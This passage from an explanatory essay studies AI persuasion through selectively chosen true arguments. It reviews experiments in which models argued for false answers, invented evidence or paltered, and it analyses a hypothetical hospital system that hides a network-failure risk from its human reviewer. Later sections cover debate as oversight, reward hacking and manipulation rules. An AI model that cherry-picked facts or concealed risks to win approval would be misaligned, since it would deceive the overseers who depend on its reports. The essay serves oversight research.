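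It is unclear how far these results apply to a persuader that never lies. When the AIs defended a wrong answer, they made false statements in 94 per cent of conversations. They had little reason to mislead people with true statements alone, and conversations with misleading statements but no false ones made up only 1.4 per cent of the total.

### A quiz with money at stake

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Some of the 888 quiz takers worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader who tried to steer them to an assigned answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly chose whether the assigned answer was right or wrong. Claude's safeguards did not stop it from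 producing untruthful content.

People working alone got 70.2 per cent of the questions right. Claude raised this to 82.4 per cent when it argued for correct answers and lowered it to 55.1 per cent when it argued for wrong ones. The human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in either direction.

As a share of the answers it could change, Claude was nearly twice as effective when truthful as when deceptive. About 30 in every 100 answers would have been wrong without help, and a truthful Claude corrected a net 12 of them, or 41 per cent. About 70 would have been right, and a deceptive Claude turned a net 15 of them wrong, or 22 per cent. Deception had the larger effect in points because more answers were right to begin with. For the human persuaders the figures were 26 and 11 per cent, a slightly larger ratio. The advantage of truthful persuasion may come partly from what people already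 knew, since someone who is right about a quiz question has often learned the answer, while someone who is wrong may have guessed.

Quiz takers also became warier of Claude when it argued for wrong answers. Its success rate fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each further question, but did not clearly fall when it argued for right answers. The hospital reviewer would need to see several proposals to become warier in the same way, and would need to recognise which ones had been misleading.

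### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

A 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The AI argued only against the theories, so the study could not show whether truth had an advantage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had AIs argue both for and against such theories with 3,996 Americans.

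Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. Starting from that description, the AI argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false.

| AI and its instructions | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
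|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, free to invent evidence | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, free to invent evidence | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free to invent evidence | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4, free to invent evidence | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, free to invent evidence | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |

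When the AI could invent evidence, truth had no consistent advantage in how far it moved beliefs on average. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it argued for the theory. But large shifts in that experiment were more common towards the truth, with 16 per cent of people moving at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. The false beliefs were also easy to undo, since people believed the theory less than they had at the start once a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims.

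The experiment in the third row comes closest to the hospital case. When GPT-4o had to use accurate arguments, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but stayed about as good at arguing against them. In 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, often because it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations, which explains part of the drop in its ability to promote the theories.

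In the rest, the AI did argue for the theory, and its effect was roughly 8 points, or 64 per cent of its effect when it could invent evidence. In a matched comparison, arguing against the theory was only about 3 points more effective. So an AI told to make only accurate claims, which it mostly did, could still move people some way towards conclusions that were nearly always false. Costello and colleagues suggest that it did this by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

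Truth's advantage may well be smaller in the hospital reviewer's case. Someone who uses only true statements to argue that the Moon landings were fake soon runs out of suggestive facts. But the hospital system has ten true considerations on each side, so a rule against lying hardly limits it, whichever side it takes.

### Is it the listener who resists, or the persuader?

A persuader may do worse with false conclusions because listeners see through them, or because it argues for them badly. Only the first would mean that the listener's judgment gives truth its advantage. GPT-5.2 is an extreme example of the second. Costello and colleagues gave it the same permission to invent evidence as the other recent models, but it usually argued against the conspiracy theory it was supposed to promote, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Truth's large advantage in those conversations came from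 how the persuader behaved.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The AIs gave up their assigned answer in 8 per cent of the conversations where it was false and in one of the 1,467 where it was true. Excluding these concessions from the pooled comparison makes truth's advantage smaller and no longer statistically significant. But this may exclude too much, because an AI sometimes conceded when a participant raised good objections.

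The human advisers had trouble arguing against their own beliefs. They succeeded with 43 per cent of the false answers they had given, but with only 26 per cent of those they had rejected. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations.

A model can also be better at arguing for a view it already leans towards, whether or not that view is true. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. This is partly a question of values, so neither answer is simply true. GPT-4o moved opinions towards whichever view the researchers assigned it, but moved them further when arguing that feminism has not gone far enough. It also moved them in that direction when it had no assigned view.

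Models usually lean towards the true answer on factual questions, so an advantage that comes from the model's lean can look like one that comes from truth. Jones and colleagues point out that their results for AI can't separate the two. If a supplier had trained the hospital system to favour its own software, the system's lean would help the case for that software whether or not it was any good.

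### People argue back less against AI

Listeners test an argument partly by objecting to it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

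Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans. Many said it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in arguing.

No objection from the hospital reviewer will change the system's goal, but objecting can still be worthwhile because the reply may reveal a weakness. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, some participants read only a message stating the AI's answer, without reasons or discussion. These messages worked slightly more often for false answers (32 per cent) than for true ones (25 per cent). In conversations about similar questions, the AI succeeded 48 per cent of the time with false answers and 81 per cent with true ones. Participants' growing experience of the AI may explain part of that gap, but it still suggests that discussion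 helps expose false positions, and a listener who doesn't object loses some of that help.

### What an opponent changes

If listeners won't object, or don't know what to object to, someone else can object for them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, and a less informed judge decides between them.

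*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge can question a single AI that argues for one answer. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the AIs had read. Software marked any quotation that matched the story exactly, so the judge knew it was genuine. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time with no help, 78 per cent with a consultant and 88 per cent with a debate. For judges that were themselves language models, the figures were 48, 54 and 76 per cent.

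Khan and colleagues then made the AIs more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and selecting the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. Selecting arguments this way, which again follows the effect rule, made judges of debates more accurate. Judges who heard a single consultant became less accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one.

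An opponent makes this difference because it can supply what the other side leaves out. A lone consultant defending the wrong answer can quote the story accurately but avoid the passage that settles the question. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' mistakes in an earlier experiment with human consultants happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. If a debater tries this, the opponent will usually bring up the missing passage in the next reply. In the hospital, a second system trying to get the proposal rejected would have good reason to mention network failures.

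Debate works less well without a text that settles the question. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 was both debater and consultant. About half of the 507 human participants began with a false belief about their topic. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, while accuracy with a consultant went from 51 to 49 per cent. But these two groups had fewer than 100 judges each, so the difference between their final scores could be chance, and 58 per cent is not far above what guessing would achieve. When the researchers combined several judges' answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy after debate reached 65 per cent.

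Among AI judges given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent after reading debates, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be chance. A hospital that replaced the reviewer with a cheap model as judge of the debate might therefore gain nothing.

Having an opponent argue back doesn't cancel the effect of a widening gap in ability either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes research comparing four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but all four methods failed more often as the stronger system improved.

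### When approval is the reward

Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. Like a reward for changing minds, this gives a model no reason to avoid errors that people miss. Khan and colleagues' consultants show the danger on a small scale, although the researchers selected among arguments from already trained models rather than retraining them. They selected arguments only by what a judge would approve, which unintentionally made the wrong answers harder to resist. In the British political experiments of 2025, changes that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

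Newer work uses debate during training. Carro and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which models trained by debating in front of a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. They also describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and the first replies before an AI judge decides. Compared with standard training on an AI judge's ratings, this reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task well. An opponent that looks for errors makes it harder to win approval with a wrong answer, but both sides can still learn what the judge tends to overlook.

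### The experiment nobody has run

No study has yet tested a persuader that is allowed to state only true facts, has a detailed model of the listener, and argues for either side. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate and had it argue for both sides, but its only information about its listeners was what they wrote. In the MindGames experiments, o3 sometimes had a full model of the listener, but it always argued for the option that a fully informed listener would reject.

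Researchers could fill this gap by extending a test in which an AI picks five facts from a fixed list and knows more about some listeners than others. They would measure the quality of two products beforehand, so that there is a right choice, and randomly assign the AI to argue for the better or the worse one. If knowing more about the buyers helped the AI sell the worse products more than the better ones, its better understanding of them would itself be weakening the protection that their judgment provides.

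Truth can't keep much of an advantage against a persuader that nearly always wins, unless the persuader looks at the evidence before it picks a side. Suppose it argues for true and false conclusions equally often and succeeds 95 per cent of the time overall. Even if it never fails with a true conclusion, it must succeed with 90 per cent of the false ones. So its success in persuading a listener justifies raising their confidence in the conclusion from 50 per cent to at most 53 per cent.

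## What do rules for AI systems say about tailored true arguments?

If a persuader can convince listeners of false conclusions almost as often as true ones, they need some protection besides their own judgment. AI developers and lawmakers have written rules against manipulation, and the hospital reviewer's case is a useful test of those rules.

### Google DeepMind's definitions

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a 2024 paper by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, distinguishes most sharply between giving reasons and manipulating. They define rational persuasion as using relevant facts and sound reasons, much as Akbulut and colleagues later did. They call an AI's output manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade people's decisions. They also separate process harm,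 which comes from the method of persuasion, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person then does. For example, if someone gives a child a nutritious meal for good reasons, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient, the allergic reaction is an outcome harm. They rate rational persuasion as "No" for process harm.

The system's five facts look like rational persuasion under these definitions, and its knowledge of the reviewer doesn't change that. El-Sayed and colleagues see "little inherent process harm in personalisation" and suggest that persuaders may even have a responsibility to fit reasons to the listener, such as when urging someone with a history of burnout to take a break. They worry that personalisation makes manipulation more effective, as when a persuader uses fearmongering on an anxious person.

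But they also list cherry-picking as a mechanism of harmful persuasion, along with decoys and default options, and the system does cherry-pick. So their account, like the bypassing view, doesn't settle the case, because a one-sided set of good reasons still engages the listener's reasoning.

Google DeepMind's later work narrows the gap a little. The 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues requires a rational persuader to have transparent goals, and the system's goals are not transparent. In September 2025 the company also added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards. The addition covers models that could change many people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm, so a single approval in one hospital would fall far below the threshold.

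### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the techniques distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or somebody else. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Radel-Cormann (2025) notes in *Prohibited AI practices* that the guidelines the European Commission adopted on the ban two days later are non-binding.

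The Commission contrasts manipulation with "lawful persuasion" in its guidelines. It describes a system that presents arguments "in a way that appeals to reason and emotions" but explains its objectives and how it works (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives personalised recommendations from transparent algorithms as an example of lawful persuasion. Tailoring is therefore lawful if the system is open about it. The hospital system is not open about its goal, so it doesn't fit this description, but that alone doesn't make it illegal.

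The phrase "informed decision" fits the reviewer's case better than the idea of bypassing reason. The reviewer reasons well but can't make an informed decision without knowing what happens when the hospital's network fails. It is less clear whether the system used a banned technique, because the Commission's contrast between appealing to reason and exploiting weaknesses doesn't clearly cover this case.

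Even if it did, the ban would apply only if significant harm was likely. Harm to patients counts, because the Act covers harm to people other than the one being persuaded. The system's persuasion might therefore be illegal if the new software loses drug orders whenever the network fails, but the same five arguments are probably legal if the software is safer than the old one. This test makes sense in a law against serious harm, but it doesn't settle whether the system wronged the reviewer.

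Lawyers also disagree about intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the guidelines as banning influence below awareness only when someone intends significant harm, which might permit manipulation for the user's benefit. DLA Piper says the ban doesn't require a human to intend deception. Privacy World's reading is hard to accept because the Act covers harm that is merely likely. That reading would also exclude most cases where software learned to manipulate without anybody wanting it to.

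A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This ban also applies only to distortion that goes beyond lawful persuasion, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. It does not cover someone who is vulnerable only because they are having a bad night during an outage.

### Anthropic's constitution

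Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. It tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. This rule is close to the bypassing view, but it doesn't settle the reviewer's case. The memory of the outage may be a weakness or useful experience, and the reviewer thinks about the supplier's record either way.

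The constitution's honesty rules forbid Claude to create false impressions on purpose, including through "technically true statements or selective framings". The system breaks this rule if it tries to pass off the five arguments to the reviewer as a fair summary. But Claude may write one-sided material on request, so the rule probably allows a document that everyone involved knows is "The case for the new software".

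Anthropic also tells Claude to treat it as a warning sign if it is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. This resembles Breakey's sunlight test. A geometry teacher could easily tell a pupil, "I picked this proof because I thought you'd follow it." The hospital system would have to tell the reviewer, "I compared 252 sets of arguments and picked the one you were least likely to reject." The test separates these two cases well, but the system has to apply it to itself, so the test offers little protection against a system that has learned to see nothing wrong with its methods.

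### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI deals with selection most directly in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) told the model never to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". It listed concealing relevant facts and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" among the ways of steering. These methods need not bypass anyone's reason, so the rule avoids the gap. It would forbid the hospital system's method if the system wanted approval for reasons of its own. Good intentions would not excuse the method, because OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously.

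But suppose the software's supplier had told the system to win approval. The agenda would then be the supplier's. The 2025 Spec let developers have a model argue from a chosen point of view, and OpenAI acknowledged that users might not know about it. By default, the Spec also counted withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as lying by omission, but developers could override that default within OpenAI's usage policies. So the reviewer would read the same page in either case, but the rule could forbid or permit the system's method depending on where the goal came from.

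OpenAI published a revised version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It rests on five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that one of them, facilitating human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Objectivity is still the default, according to 林's Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (2026). Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess that the user would like it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. The passage committing OpenAI not to let anyone use its models for manipulation did not change.

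Under a new passage on prediction, GPT may consider how a user would respond to missing information or more time to think, and may raise these points. But it should not treat its forecast of what the user would decide as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI seems to have been thinking of a model that acts on its guesses about people's deeper wishes. The passage also rules out defending the hospital system on the grounds that the reviewer would have approved anyway after reading all twenty considerations.

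The new guidance on context is less helpful to the reviewer. The model should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what people want and, according to Mowshowitz's summary, should work them in silently or naturally where possible. This improves conversation, but a reviewer who doesn't know what the system remembers can't correct for it.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also describes the 2026 Spec's section on human oversight, which says the model should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring. If the reviewer counts as an overseer in OpenAI's sense, this seems to forbid hiding the network problem, whoever set the system's goal. The reviewer would then have more protection than an ordinary customer.

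### Give the strongest considerations on both sides

The rules so far mostly depend on what a message contains or what its sender wants. Developers could also regulate how a system chooses its arguments. The 2025 Spec partly did this by calling for the strongest arguments for each position, with attention to each position in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it.

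Under such a rule, the reviewer would hear about both dosing errors and network failures. The rule still allows nearly all useful tailoring, because the system can explain each point in terms the reviewer will follow.

Giving both sides equal space can mislead, however. Suppose fifteen independent facts favour the software and five count against it, and each fact doubles or halves the odds. Together they favour the software by about 1,000 to 1, but a summary with five facts on each side leaves the odds where they started. A summary with three facts for and one against keeps the proportion but favours the software by only 4 to 1. The simplest remedy is to tell the reviewer how many facts the system found on each side.

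Making sure that the objections are the strongest ones is harder. A system could win approval by listing objections that this reviewer will dismiss. A hospital could ask a few people who haven't read the proposal to write down their objections to the software, then check whether the proposal covers them. Suppose this group has a 40 per cent chance of thinking of any given objection. They would probably miss a single omission, but if the system left one objection out of each of five proposals, they would have a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one.

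Automated checks are cheaper but detect less. *SpecEval* (2025) used AI judges to score 16 models against the behaviour their developers had promised. When the judge came from the same company as the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 per cent on Anthropic's constitution of the time. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent on OpenAI's rules, but did worse on some important ones, such as avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, but the larger problem is that a judge given only the five arguments has no information about the other fifteen considerations.

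### Give every listener the same case

A ban on personal versions would stop Mitchell's politician Peter from presenting himself differently to each voter, and would let listeners compare what they were told. But it would not make a persuader choose arguments for their strength. Suppose either the reviewer or the reviewer's colleague might make the decision. In the invented figures, the outage record has a 70 per cent chance of persuading the reviewer and a 35 per cent chance of persuading the colleague, an average of about 53 per cent. The argument about dosing errors averages about 38 per cent. A system aiming for approval would therefore give both of them the outage record.

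This is less effective than tailoring, which would succeed 65 per cent of the time. But the colleague is worse off, because a tailored case would have included the much stronger argument about dosing errors. And if only one person decides, the rule has no effect, because the system can write for the reviewer and send everyone else a copy.

The rule also excludes a lot of good explanation. El-Sayed and colleagues think that arguments in a language or jargon the listener can't understand don't count as rational persuasion, so a single text for nurses, accountants and engineers wouldn't count as rational persuasion for some of them. At least for documents, the rule is the easiest of the four requirements to check, since the hospital only has to keep every version and compare them. Conversations are harder to check because people ask different questions.

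### Do not use a model of the individual

This requirement targets exactly what the hospital system did, but it is hard to say what counts as a model. An AI without a profile can still learn about people from their messages, as it could in the British political experiments. One sceptical question about forecasts would tell the hospital system what it needed to know. A ban that also covered what an AI learns from messages would stop the system from answering that question properly.

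It would also prevent the largest amount of useful tailoring. If this reviewer has watched doctors ignore warnings for years, the system could not, on that basis alone, mention that doctors must give a reason before dismissing the software's warnings. It also could not leave out what the reviewer already knows.

A narrower version seems better, in which one system chooses the considerations without any information about the reviewer. A second system, which knows the reviewer, would explain them but could not add or drop any. The reviewer would get the benefits of a good teacher, and nobody would have picked the arguments for their effect on that reviewer. The hospital could enforce this by controlling what data the first system receives, which is easier than working out a system's motives. It could also compare the two systems' lists to check that nothing was added or dropped. The second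 system might still spend two pages on outages and one line on network failures, so the rules would also have to limit how much space each point gets.

### Give the listener an equally capable adviser

In experiments on debate, judges did better when a second AI could point out what the first had left out. An adviser of this kind could also tell the reviewer that the outage record comes first because the first AI has information about the reviewer's bad night. No rule about the proposal's contents would provide that explanation. Using an adviser leaves useful tailoring in place and may add some.

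Giving the reviewer an adviser takes money and time. An adviser that aims to get every proposal rejected will also choose arguments for their effect, as any persuader does. One that aims to help the reviewer decide well would be better, but somebody has to check that this really is its aim. The adviser also needs its own access to the evidence, because it can't spot a missing fact by reading only the facts the persuader included.

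A hospital could test whether the two systems are equally capable on old decisions whose results it now knows. Each system would argue each side. If one won 80 per cent of the time whichever side it took, they would not be equally capable. The adviser should also come from a different company, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots.

### When the system explains its own proposal

Even if an overseer asks an AI system for every consideration relevant to its proposal, someone has to choose which ones the overseer reads. Suppose the system found 2,000 and the overseer has an hour. At a minute each, the overseer could read 60, or 3 per cent. The system has the most information about the proposal, so it is the obvious one to choose the 60, but it also gains if the proposal is approved.

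The requirement to give everyone the same case helps least here, because there is only one reviewer. It would help more if the hospital drew the reviewer at random from a pool after the system had submitted its proposal. The system would then have to write for the whole pool, and nobody would need to inspect the system for a hidden model of one person. But the system could still exploit whatever the pool's members have in common, and a small hospital may have only one person qualified to decide.

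Choosing the considerations separately from explaining them works better, especially if the hospital sets the questions before it sees the proposal. The system would answer each question with the strongest points on both sides and list everything else for the reviewer to sample. It could still leave the network problem off the list. When the system knows far more about the software than anyone in the hospital, only an adviser with their own access to the software is likely to notice. Such an adviser is worth paying for when the purchase is large, but occasional checks by people who write their own objections may be enough for routine changes.

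The hospital could also reduce the system's incentive to win over the reviewer. It could have the system forecast outages and dosing errors under each option, then score the forecasts a year later instead of rewarding approvals. However, it could score only the forecasts for the option it chose.

The hospital could also use the system's model of the reviewer to help the reviewer, by requiring the system to state at the top of the proposal which omitted consideration would be most likely to change this reviewer's mind. A system that understands the reviewer well enough to hide the network problem can also name it. After some decisions, the hospital could show the reviewer the other omitted considerations. If one of them regularly changed the reviewer's mind when the named one had not, the system would be either bad at predicting the reviewer's reactions or dishonest.
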